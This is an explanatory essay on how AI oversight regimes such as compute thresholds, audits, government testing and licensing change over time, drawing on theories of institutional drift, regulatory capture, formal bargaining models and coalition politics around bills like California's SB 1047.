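# How Industry and Political Coalitions Reshape AI Oversight over Time

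## What AI oversight consists of, and how institutions change after they are created

AI oversight is the work governments do to check the companies developing artificial intelligence. They write rules for these companies, inspect or test their systems, and in some cases decide whether a company may go ahead. The rules, bodies and procedures a government uses for this make up its oversight regime. Most regimes aimed at general-purpose AI date from 2023 or later, and legislators and officials began revising several of them within a year or two, sometimes before companies' duties had taken effect.

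This kind of revision is normal. A law records a bargain among the people who had the votes when it passed, but agency staff, judges, company lawyers and the next legislature apply it afterwards. Political scientists who study pensions, parliaments and safety regulators have terms for what happens to a rule after it passes, including repairs to bad rules as well as damage to good ones. Most of these terms apply to AI with little adjustment.

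### The four instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in operations (single arithmetical steps), above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Training past the threshold triggers the duties, so ordinarily the developer does the counting and no official has to exercise judgement. Legislators or regulators can later change the number, the method of counting, the duties above the threshold, and any power to designate models below it. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts, before the Act passed, to raise the EU's number so that fewer models would count as advanced.

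An audit is an examination of a developer by someone outside the company. Depending on the law, a fixed date, a new model or an incident can trigger one. The auditor decides whether the developer has met the standard, so the choice of auditor matters a good deal. The company or an agency may make that choice. In some proposals, the government approves private bodies, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the developer picks one. Nearly everything about an audit can change without a change to the sentence in the law that requires it, including the standard, the auditor's access to models and staff, who pays, and how much of the result is made public.

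In government testing, public employees run an AI model themselves to check, for example, whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. They often get access through a voluntary agreement, though a statute can require it. The testing body decides what to test and report, but it frequently has no power to hold back a model's release. Its mission, budget, staff and access can all change, often by ministerial decision alone. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security, without needing a new law from Parliament.

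Where the law requires a licence, a company may not act until an official approves. Most countries require this kind of approval before a medicine can be sold, and the United States has used licences to control exports of advanced AI chips. The company applies and an agency decides, usually with some room for judgement. Later governments can change the criteria, the exemptions, the conditions attached to an approval and the fees. They can also change the policy in practice without changing the legal text, for example by taking two years to approve an application instead of two weeks.

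### Drift, conversion, layering and displacement

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen sort slow institutional changes into four modes, following an inventory that Streeck and Thelen published in 2005.

Policy drift is the least visible way institutions change. A rule's text stays the same, but its effects change because the world around it does. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) used the idea to explain how American social programmes came to protect people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced, even though most of the programmes had survived attempts to cut them.

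The federal minimum wage in the United States is a standard example of policy drift, which *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) lists first. The wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In July 2026 it completed its 17th year at that level, the longest period without an increase since the wage began in 1938 (Fortune, 2026). The law does not adjust the wage automatically for inflation, so the wage buys less each year. The Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* puts the loss since 2009 at 30%, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage* puts it at 34%. Congress never voted for a cut of that size. Drift can be reversed when enough legislators vote for an increase, as Congress has done 22 times since 1938, including after the wage lost 30% of its value during the 1980s and 20% between the mid-1990s and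 2007.

Those who gain from drift therefore have a reason to keep legislators from assembling the votes for an update. Hacker's example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and could then hold off new state rules just by preventing any revision of the clause. Galvin and Hacker point out that blocking an update is usually far easier in American politics than passing one, and is harder to trace to a particular group. Drift can also happen without anyone intending it, because legislators are busy or cannot agree.

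In conversion, the text again stays the same, but people actively put the institution to a new purpose. Mahoney and Thelen cite the YMCA, which new leaders redirected over many years from a mainly religious mission to general community work. Ambiguity makes this possible, because new leaders can more easily reinterpret a rule when its aims are vague or when many different officials apply it.

Layering means adding new rules beside old ones in a way that changes how the old ones work. For example, if a state leaves its neighbourhood schools unchanged but adds vouchers that parents can spend elsewhere, the vouchers may eventually undermine the local schools and their local funding. Layering suits people who have enough power to amend a rule but not enough to repeal it.

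Displacement happens when a new institution replaces an old one. It can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as people defect from the old institution to a new competitor. Mahoney and Thelen cite market institutions gaining ground on state-controlled ones in China and Cuba.

Hacker uses a grid to show when to expect each kind of change, as do Mahoney and Thelen. Both grids consider how easily opponents can block formal change and how much discretion people have in applying the rule. Hacker also counts the strength of the rule's supporters. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their grid from Hacker's work but fill in the boxes differently.

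| Political setting | Grid | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal change is easy to block | Hacker | Drift | Conversion |
| Formal change is easy to block | Mahoney and Thelen | Layering | Drift |
| Formal change is hard to block | Hacker | Layering | Formal revision |
| Formal change is hard to block | Mahoney and Thelen | Displacement | Conversion |

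Hacker reasons that reformers who cannot pass a bill will work within the existing rule if it is loose enough, and let it erode if it is not. Mahoney and Thelen think that people who can veto a bill can often veto a reinterpretation too, which makes conversion difficult where bills are easy to block. They add that these vetoes may protect an old rule without stopping anyone from attaching a new one to it. The federal minimum wage offers some support for both accounts. It is a fixed number that leaves officials no discretion, and bills to change it are easy to block in Congress. It drifted, as Hacker predicts. Many states have also set higher minimums of their own, which looks a lot like layering.

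For AI, the disagreement matters most where an agency has wide discretion and the legislature is deadlocked. Hacker's grid suggests that officials will turn such an agency to new purposes, while Mahoney and Thelen's suggests that it will more likely fall behind the technology as those with veto power do nothing.

### Agencies and later majorities

The four modes describe what happens to a rule. A separate pair of terms identifies who has moved away from the original bargain.

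Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency departs from what the coalition that created it wanted. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described this in 1987 as a problem of delegation, in which legislators hand a task to officials who have their own preferences and whom they cannot watch all the time. Unlike policy drift, which can happen without anyone acting, bureaucratic drift results from what officials do, and it can make a rule stronger. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under a compromise that left it weak, more or less by design. In Robert Lieberman's account, as retold by Mahoney and Thelen, enforcement officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

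Coalitional drift occurs when later political majorities depart from what the enacting coalition wanted. Over the twentieth century, it turned the British House of Lords into a chamber that few of the people who built it as a hereditary body would have voted for. A Liberal government curtailed its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. The chamber survived, though Labour had initially committed to abolishing it, and has since become a defender of civil liberties.

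Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that guarding against one of these kinds of drift exposes a law to the other, because an agency that answers closely to current legislators will be just as responsive to their successors. Jonathan Macey replied in 1992 that designing an agency carefully could limit both. A change can be described by both its mode and the kind of drift that caused it. For example, if a new government tells a testing body to stop studying safety and start promoting exports, the mode is conversion and the cause is coalitional drift.

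### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is critics' first explanation when a rule changes in a way they dislike, but the term is usually defined too loosely. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, donations, the prospect of a job, or control over the information that officials see. This definition excludes bad rules that companies did not influence, as well as rules that benefit the public, even if companies lobbied for them. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, since regulators often lack the technical knowledge that companies have.

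The older, narrower model of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* when arguing against writing new laws for AI. In Stigler's model, established firms want strict rules. A licence requirement costs a large company little relative to its revenue but may stop a small one from starting up. With fewer rivals, the large company keeps its customers and can charge them more. Wei and colleagues say that most people who talk about capture in AI policy have this version in mind. Their own definition also covers companies that lobby to weaken or prevent a rule, which is what most of the experts they interviewed feared.

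*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that a charge of regulatory capture should require more evidence than it usually comes with. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the literature is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney reasoned that the Commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising hardly at all, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have long cited the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records a prediction by an interested party and contains no direct evidence of what the Commission did.

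They make a similar complaint about a more recent case. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred in 1992 that the cost of compliance now protected these firms from new competitors. That may be so, but the limits might equally have lasted because of inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support.

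Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which Wallach quotes in a review of their book, also sets a standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture has to show that regulation, in law or in application, moved consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interests of the industry, and that this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This standard is stricter than Wei and colleagues' because a single bad decision would not qualify and a company's influence has to be deliberate.

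### Three test cases

Suppose a legislature raises a compute threshold after companies show, with accurate evidence, that the old threshold covered harmless models. The companies influenced the decision, but the outcome serves the public, so this is not capture under either definition.

The case is harder to classify if the companies were sincere but wrong. Industry influence still produced a bad outcome, which seems to satisfy both of Wei and colleagues' conditions for capture. Yet they also write that capture requires regulation that "unjustly prioritizes" private interests over public ones, and an honest mistake that everybody believed does not fit that description well. A single mistake would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition anyway, because it requires a pattern.

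Next, a party campaigns on lighter regulation, wins, and cuts the audit requirement. This is coalitional drift. It is also capture only if industry influence produced the change and the change harms the public. Industry influence is difficult to establish when the party might have made the same cut without industry donations, and the fact that companies welcomed the cut is weak evidence that they caused it.

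In the last case, large developers persuade a government to adopt a demanding licence that they can afford and their smaller competitors cannot. This is the kind of regulation Stigler described. Under the two-condition test, however, the developers' motive does not determine whether it is capture. If the licence also prevents serious accidents, and the safety is worth the lost competition, then self-interested companies have lobbied for a good rule. If the requirements add cost and little safety, the licence is capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, and also by Carpenter and Moss's if there is evidence of a pattern and of intent. Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss distrust that inference because a rule can burden small firms without anyone having designed it to.

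All of these verdicts depend on knowing what the public interest is, and people disagree about that. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty, and these can conflict. Someone who prioritizes innovation may see a higher compute threshold as a correction, while someone who prioritizes safety may see it as a concession. Dickinson, who holds that general law on fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what AI can do, would presumably think that repealing many AI-specific rules benefits the public, regardless of who lobbied for it.

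In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a way to narrow the dispute. He would define the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and then ask whether industry pressure has led an agency to depart from them. Capture then comes in degrees, from a slight tilt in the industry's favour to policy that the industry in effect writes. Carpenter warns that inefficiency alone does not show capture, and that agencies also depart from statutes for reasons unconnected with industry.

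The benchmark works reasonably well for a testing body or a licensing office, whose actions can depart from its mandate, but badly when the legislature rewrites the law. The amended statute then becomes the standard of comparison, so an agency that faithfully applies a gutted law meets the benchmark. It therefore gives little help with Colorado, New York and the European Union, which all revised their AI laws by amendment.

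## Why rules need repeated revision, and who gains from revising them

Steven Callander of Stanford has helped build two formal models that bear on why legislatures amend their own statutes and what supporters of an amendment give up to get it. In the first, the world changes in a way that helps one side and hurts the other, so legislators cannot agree on a repair. In the second, the rule gets worse for everyone, so legislators agree to repair it, but whoever writes the bill demands something in return. Neither model is about AI, but both show what to expect of rules in a field that keeps changing.

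### When legislators cannot agree on a repair

Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, start with a simple equation:

outcome = policy + shock

The policy is a number representing what the rule requires, with higher numbers meaning stricter oversight of AI developers. The shock is a change in circumstances after the rule has passed. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and everyone sees it when it happens. A positive shock makes the same text stricter in practice, for example because ordinary models grow until they cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. A negative shock makes it laxer, for example because developers learn to build models with dangerous abilities using less computation.

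Each legislator has an ideal point, the outcome they would most like to see. A legislator's loss is the squared distance between the actual outcome and that point. An outcome 2 units away is therefore four times as bad as one that is 1 unit away, so legislators dislike swings even if the outcome matches their ideal point on average.

Passing a bill takes a supermajority, as in the US Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. Callander and Krehbiel therefore follow three legislators: the median, who proposes bills, and one pivotal legislator on each side, whose support a bill needs.

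Suppose the median legislator's ideal point is 0, the pivotal legislators' ideal points are -1.2 and 1.2, and the existing rule is at 0. A shock of +1 moves the outcome to 1. The median legislator would like to lower the policy to -1, which would bring the outcome back to 0. But the right-hand pivotal legislator votes no, because the change would move the outcome from 0.2 to 1.2 away from their ideal point. After a shock of -1, the left-hand pivotal legislator blocks the opposite change for the same reason. In both cases the rule stays at 0 and the outcome remains 1 away from the median legislator's ideal point.

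Before the shock, both pivotal legislators would gain from a promise to offset it, since neither knows whom it will favor. Afterwards, the one it favored would break the promise. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, describes this as a general problem in politics. Because politicians can break their promises, they miss deals that would have benefited all of them, so they need ways to commit themselves. For example, a majority may give up its right to amend a committee's bill so that the committee will be willing to produce one.

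The legislature can also delegate the policy choice to an agency. Suppose the agency's ideal point is 0.3. It chooses a policy of -0.7 after a shock of +1 and a policy of 1.3 after a shock of -1, so the outcome is 0.3 both times.

| Legislator | Ideal point | Average cost of the fixed rule | Cost with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand pivotal | -1.2 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Median | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
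| Right-hand pivotal | 1.2 | 2.44 | 0.81 |

All three prefer the agency, even though they could never have agreed on a revision themselves. The agency's advantage is that it can act without legislators' votes; it does not need to know anything they don't. The supermajority requirement then protects the agency's revision, because overruling it would make one of the pivotal legislators worse off. Stephenson (2013) points to a similar effect in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*: dividing legislative power makes laws harder to pass but also harder to repeal, so the usual claim that it produces fewer and more moderate laws is incomplete and sometimes wrong.

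The example counts only the period after the shock. In the full model, the agency is also in place during a calm first period, when the old rule is working as intended. This makes legislators more selective about which agency they accept, and the left-hand pivotal legislator would refuse any agency above about 0.19.

A very large shock can leave the median legislator better off than a medium one. If the shock is +2, the outcome of 2 is stricter than even the right-hand pivotal legislator wants, so that legislator will accept anything down to 0.4. The median proposes a bill that produces 0.4, and it passes. The median's loss is 0.16, compared with 1 after the smaller shock. This follows from the standard theory of gridlock that Callander and Krehbiel build on, though they limit their own results to shocks too small to have this effect.

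Legislators can also delegate while limiting what the agency may choose. In one of Callander and Krehbiel's examples, the pivotal legislators are at 0 and 2, the median is below 1, the old rule is at 1.5 and the shocks are half a point. If the legislature must choose between granting full freedom and not delegating, it will delegate only to an agency between 1.39 and 1.54. If it can set limits, it will delegate to any agency between 1 and 2. But the median legislator will then also limit nearly all the agencies that would otherwise have received full freedom, because limits pull the outcome toward the median's side. Those agencies can no longer offset every shock, and the legislature as a whole is worse off. Some of the rigidity in agencies' mandates may therefore exist because it benefited the person who drafted them.

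### Bureaucratic drift against coalitional drift

Callander and Krehbiel's model keeps the agency's ideal point fixed, although real agencies get new leaders. The following extension uses their cost formula and the numbers above, but it is not part of their model.

Let c be the chance that a later coalition takes over the agency and moves its ideal point from 0.3 to 1.2. At 1.2, the agency costs the median 1.44. The median's expected cost from delegating is then:

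0.09 × (1 - c) + 1.44 × c = 0.09 + 1.35c

This stays below 1, the loss under the fixed rule, until c passes about 67%, so the median would accept quite a high risk of losing the agency to the other side.

The left-hand pivotal legislator must also support the agency. For this legislator, an agency at 1.2 is 2.4 away, which means a loss of 5.76. Even with no takeover risk, delegation is only slightly better than the fixed rule for this legislator, and it becomes worse once the risk, c, passes about 5%. A small risk of a takeover can therefore stop a legislature from creating an agency that its median member strongly wants. One remedy is to start the agency closer to the left-hand legislator, who will support an agency that begins at -0.3 until c reaches about 33%.

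This extension requires a way to change the agency without a supermajority, and appointments provide one. Presidents choose the heads of most American agencies. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, studied how agencies distribute federal money and found that the share of political appointees in senior posts affects how responsive an agency is to politicians.

These numbers illustrate Horn and Shepsle's trade-off. The loss from bureaucratic drift is 0.09, because the agency sits slightly away from the median, and the loss from coalitional drift is 1.44. Legislators can reduce the first loss by using political appointees, annual budgets and frequent hearings to keep the agency close. But the next majority inherits all of these tools, which raises c. Long fixed terms and secure funding lower c but leave officials freer to follow their own views.

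The median might have to choose between two agencies. One is responsive and sits exactly at 0, but a later coalition can move it to 1.2. The other is insulated from politicians and nobody can move it, but its staff prefer 0.6, which gives the median a loss of 0.36. If the chance of a takeover is c, the median's average loss from the responsive agency is 1.44 × c. The median should therefore choose the insulated agency only if c is above 25%.

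In a 1992 comment on Macey's article, Shepsle warned that easy access to an agency also helps its creators' opponents once they gain power. Macey's position is, in effect, that a legislature can limit both the agency's departures from its creators' aims and later opponents' influence over it. That is possible in principle, but it depends on whether such designs exist and whether legislators want them. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) lists several other things legislators may want from an agency, including credit, protection from blame and benefits for their constituents.

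### When everyone wants the repair

*Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) models a world that changes in a way that benefits nobody. Callander and Martin call this decay, to distinguish it from drift, which moves benefits from one group to another. The frozen minimum wage is an example of drift, because employers gain what workers lose. The paper's example of decay is the arrival of the car. Traffic rules written for an earlier age led to the deaths of thousands of people in American cities, including many children, and everyone agreed that the rules had to change. But they could be changed in many ways, and the changes adopted favoured drivers over pedestrians.

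An AI law could become outdated in much the same way. If it requires detailed reports on a training method that developers have abandoned, companies spend money on reports that give regulators no useful information.

The model has two players. The agenda-setter proposes a revision, and the voter, whose support the revision needs, accepts it or keeps the existing rule. A rule has a position on a line, as before, and also a quality, which both players want to be as high as possible. Suppose the voter's ideal position is 0 and the agenda-setter's is 1. The rule starts at 0 in perfect condition. In each round:

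- x is the rule's present position.
- d is the amount of quality the rule will lose if nobody repairs it.
- y is the position the agenda-setter proposes in a bill that also restores full quality.
- α (alpha) is how much the voter cares about position compared with quality.

If the voter refuses, the rule stays at x and loses quality, which costs the voter αx² + d. If the voter accepts, quality is restored but the rule moves to y, which costs αy². A short-sighted agenda-setter, who thinks only about the present round, asks for as much as the voter will tolerate. That is the point where the two costs are equal:

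αy² = αx² + d

Dividing by α gives the rule for each step:

y² = x² + d/α

Each step adds d/α to the square of the rule's position, until the rule reaches the agenda-setter's ideal point and stops. With α = 1, the rule moves as follows.

| Round | Position if d = 0.04 | Position if d = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
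| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agenda-setter needs 25 rounds to get everything it wants when decay is slow, and seven when decay is four times as fast. If the voter cares more about position (α = 4), the agenda-setter needs 25 rounds even with the faster decay.

The first concessions are the largest because a small move away from the voter's ideal point does the voter little harm. The voter never makes a mistake, since every bill is at least as good for the voter as letting the rule decay. Yet the voter starts with a rule that causes no loss and ends up with one that causes a loss of 1 in every round. An outsider would find this hard to explain, because each repair comes before the decay does any harm, and the outsider sees only one side repeatedly giving way.

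Both players would be better off agreeing to a fixed compromise and then making repairs without further concessions. But the voter would have to make a large concession at the start in return for the agenda-setter's promise to ask for nothing later, and the agenda-setter would have a reason to break that promise at the next round of decay. The same problem prevented a deal between the pivotal legislators in the first model.

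Callander and Martin show that the rule still moves all the way to the agenda-setter's ideal point even when the voter can foresee where successive bills lead. If each unit of lost quality harms the voter by the same amount, as in the example, foresight does not change the path. With foresight, the rule moves faster if each further unit harms the voter more than the last, and slower if each harms the voter less.

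The voter's threat to hold out fails because the voter would eventually give in. With α = 1, once the rule has lost 1 unit of quality, the voter would rather accept the agenda-setter's ideal position than let the decay continue. The agenda-setter knows this and can wait, so the threat fails in earlier rounds too.

Foresight matters when one position works much better than all the others. A short-sighted voter would accept a move to that position if the gain in quality were large enough. A far-sighted voter may refuse it, because the agenda-setter will use later rounds of decay to push the rule even further. Opponents of sensible amendments often warn of a slippery slope, and in this case the warning would be correct.

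An agency that could repair the rule without moving it would end the slide. The voter would benefit, but the agenda-setter would be stuck with a rule at 0 forever. Callander and Martin suggest that American agencies work under such restrictive procedures partly because whoever controls the agenda gains when an agency cannot fix things by itself. Terry Moe's better-known explanation is that politicians accept clumsy agencies in order to protect current policy from future majorities. The two explanations are hard for an outside observer to tell apart, and Callander and Martin offer no test to distinguish them.

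### Where the assumptions fail

The slide depends heavily on having one permanent agenda-setter. Callander and Martin acknowledge in a footnote that elections would keep the rule moving. In a simple variation that is not in their paper, two short-sighted parties with ideal points at 0 and 1 take turns proposing, and α is 1 for both. With d = 0.04, the rule eventually alternates between 0.48 and 0.52. With d = 0.16, it alternates between 0.42 and 0.58. Decay still gives each party something to bargain with, but each loses its gains when the other proposes.

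Few real institutions give one side permanent control of the agenda. The European Union may come closest, since the European Commission alone can propose most EU legislation. But the European Parliament and the member states can amend the Commission's proposals, so it cannot make them take-it-or-leave-it offers.

Both models also assume that the players know each other's preferences. An agenda-setter who overestimates how badly the voter wants a repair will ask for too much and get nothing. Callander and Martin study a related problem, in which the voter learns how far the rule has decayed before the agenda-setter does. They have in mind a president, whose officials apply the rule every day, bargaining with a Congress that hears about problems later. The agenda-setter has to guess how much to demand, and the voter sometimes refuses. Refusals are more likely when there has been little decay,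 so a sudden crisis gets a quick repair while slow decay builds up. The voter does better than in the basic model, though the agenda-setter still wins in the end. If the agenda-setter is better informed, every bill passes, as in that model.

If each proposal to repair a rule takes time or political capital, the agenda-setter gains by waiting for the rule to deteriorate and then demanding a larger concession. If proposals take enough time or capital, the agenda-setter waits until a single bill can move the rule all the way to 1.

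Neither model includes courts, which can change what a rule means without a vote. Gersen describes two agencies that claimed less power than they might have had. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco. It later reversed its position, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that it lacked the authority. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and in 2007 the Court ruled that it could.

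These cases fit poorly with Callander and Krehbiel's model, in which an agency always uses its freedom to offset a shock. The EPA did not want to do so, while the FDA did but was stopped by a court. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover a new technology now runs a greater risk of losing in court.

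Callander and Krehbiel also assume that the agency always achieves the outcome it aims for. In Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, officials miss the outcome they aim for, and the less competent the agency, the larger the errors. These errors make everyone worse off by the same amount. In the example with the agency at 0.3, an amount of just 0.19 would lose the left-hand pivotal legislator's support, assuming the fixed rule needs no administration. Huber and McCarty add that an agency that cannot reliably comply with a statute has less reason to try, so legislators have to give it more leeway than they would like, which makes a new law less attractive to them. This seems a serious problem for AI, where an agency has to compete with the companies it oversees for people who understand the technology.

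### Rules for a fast-changing technology

If AI keeps changing quickly, its rules will need frequent revision, and a law that returns to the legislature within a year or two of passing is not suspicious in itself. The first model also strengthens the case for letting someone adjust the details without a new statute, because the loss from keeping a rule fixed grows with the square of the shock, at least until the shock is large enough for the legislature to agree on a change. The second model suggests that control of the agenda is more valuable in a fast-moving field, because each time a rule becomes outdated there is another chance to bargain.

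Revisions need not favour industry, because the arithmetic is the same whether the agenda-setter wants looser or stricter rules. A safety-minded committee chair could use an outdated law to get reluctant colleagues to agree to new duties. Neither model includes companies. In practice, they can matter a great deal by influencing who controls the agenda and what that person wants, but rules could also move steadily in their favour because the agenda-setter already agreed with them. Such a shift would fit the pattern Carpenter and Moss look for in capture, but it would lack the industry intent they also require.

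When technology changes quickly and a rule falls behind, some developers may escape duties that the legislature meant them to have. They benefit from the gap and so have a strong reason to oppose a repair, as employers did with the exemption for their health plans. This is drift, and Callander and Martin note that it tends to strengthen gridlock, whereas decay breaks it.

One way to tell drift from decay is to imagine a bill that only restores the rule's original effect. The problem is drift if a group with enough votes to block the bill would lose from it, and decay if nobody would lose. In the case of decay, the difference between that bill and the one that actually passes is roughly what the agenda-setter obtained in return for restoring the rule. Working out the original effect takes some judgement, especially when the people who wrote the law disagreed about its purpose.

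## Who forms coalitions around AI rules, and how they exert influence

In both of Callander's models, the players already know what they want, but in real legislatures, organized groups help form some of the members' views and sometimes help them win their seats. Since 2023, the groups interested in AI rules have included AI companies, safety campaigners, parents, actors and people who live near data centres, and some have changed allies.

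### Why companies organize before the public does

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $100 million a year each and spare 250 million people $4 of harm each. The public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But any one developer has a financial reason to fund a $20 million campaign against it, even if the other four pay nothing. No ordinary citizen has a financial reason to spend more than $4 defending the rule, and most will spend nothing and hope others will defend it.

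Olson thought large groups could organize if they gave their members something extra, as unions do when they offer legal help. Two other things have also helped people organize around AI. A rich donor may care enough about a public benefit to pay for a whole campaign, and a burden that is small for the country may be large enough in one town to make residents organize.

A designer applying the theory in 2023 would have expected heavy industry lobbying, which did occur. Wei and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them.

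Some designers of AI oversight schemes anticipated that industry might capture regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (April 2023), a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for private regulators under government oversight, warned about lobbying, campaign finance, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on information from companies. *Both eyes open* (March 2023), which modeled a similar scheme, called capture a difficult challenge and did not claim to solve it, but argued that many private regulators would be harder to capture than a single public one.

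Olson's theory is less helpful for predicting what companies will ask for, because developers can all have good reasons to organize and still want different laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a theory of political alliances, using limits on alcohol sales in the American South as his example. Baptists supported the limits for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same limits, which restricted their legal competitors. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public for limits that also protected bootleggers' profits.

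In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle pointed out that people often want the protection regulation can give them. Some airline executives of the time missed regulated fares, and the weavers of medieval London got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta. Unions can be bootleggers too. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labour both want regulators to shield them from competition and technological change.

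Susan Dudley reviewed the theory 35 years later, drawing on her own time in government. Her *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) found the alliance everywhere, but also found that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically from one administration to the next. AI fits this pattern quite well. In 2023, the moral argument that got the most attention in Washington was the danger of catastrophe. By 2025, child safety had become a powerful argument for rules, and competition with China a powerful argument against them.

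A rule may still be good even if some of its supporters back it for profit. Commercial motives can be hard to tell from sincere ones, because a company may both believe in a rule and profit from it. One test would be to offer the company a version of the rule that protects the public equally well without the commercial advantage, and see whether the company still supports it.

### From licensing to SB 1047

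In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

Altman's proposal put a leading AI company on the same side as researchers who feared a catastrophe. In an essay the following month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's label to this alliance and called company executives the bootleggers. So a designer in 2023 needed little foresight to see the alliance or the suspicion it would attract.

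Much of the industry disagreed with Altman, though this was easy to overlook. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* described early lobbying by Andreessen, IBM and Meta against AI rules. IBM alone had about ten full-time lobbyists working on AI.

The split became obvious in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and submit to audits. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes it as a narrow set of documentation and review duties, and contrasts the industry's fierce opposition with its earlier support for oversight. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, an AI developer that puts unusual emphasis on safety, asked for changes, got several, and wrote that the bill's benefits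 probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and non-profits that includes IBM and Meta, asked for exceptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Here the theory applies in reverse, to opposition to regulation. Academics and volunteers who valued open research made a public-spirited argument against parts of the bill, and companies that released open models had money at stake.

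Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it based strict standards on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Someone designing AI oversight in 2023 could have predicted some of this, because companies lose little by endorsing regulation in general but may lose a lot from a particular bill. According to several press reports from that period cited by Wei and colleagues, companies were less keen on regulation in private than in public. But I doubt anyone would have guessed that Musk and the actors' union would be on one side and OpenAI on the other.

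### Children, jobs, electricity and the populist right

Groups with little interest in frontier models have since become some of the most effective participants in AI politics. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that she wanted Congress to pass federal protections first, including her own bill on children's online safety. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Blackburn had been working on her bill since before ChatGPT came out, so someone designing AI oversight in 2023 could have seen that child-safety campaigners would take an interest in AI, but it was less obvious that they could defeat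 a measure the industry badly wanted.

Labour's involvement was easy to foresee after Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Other professions may follow. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and financial firms, among others, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from them as well as from AI companies. If he is right, pressure from industries that compete with AI companies could make rules stricter than the public interest requires.

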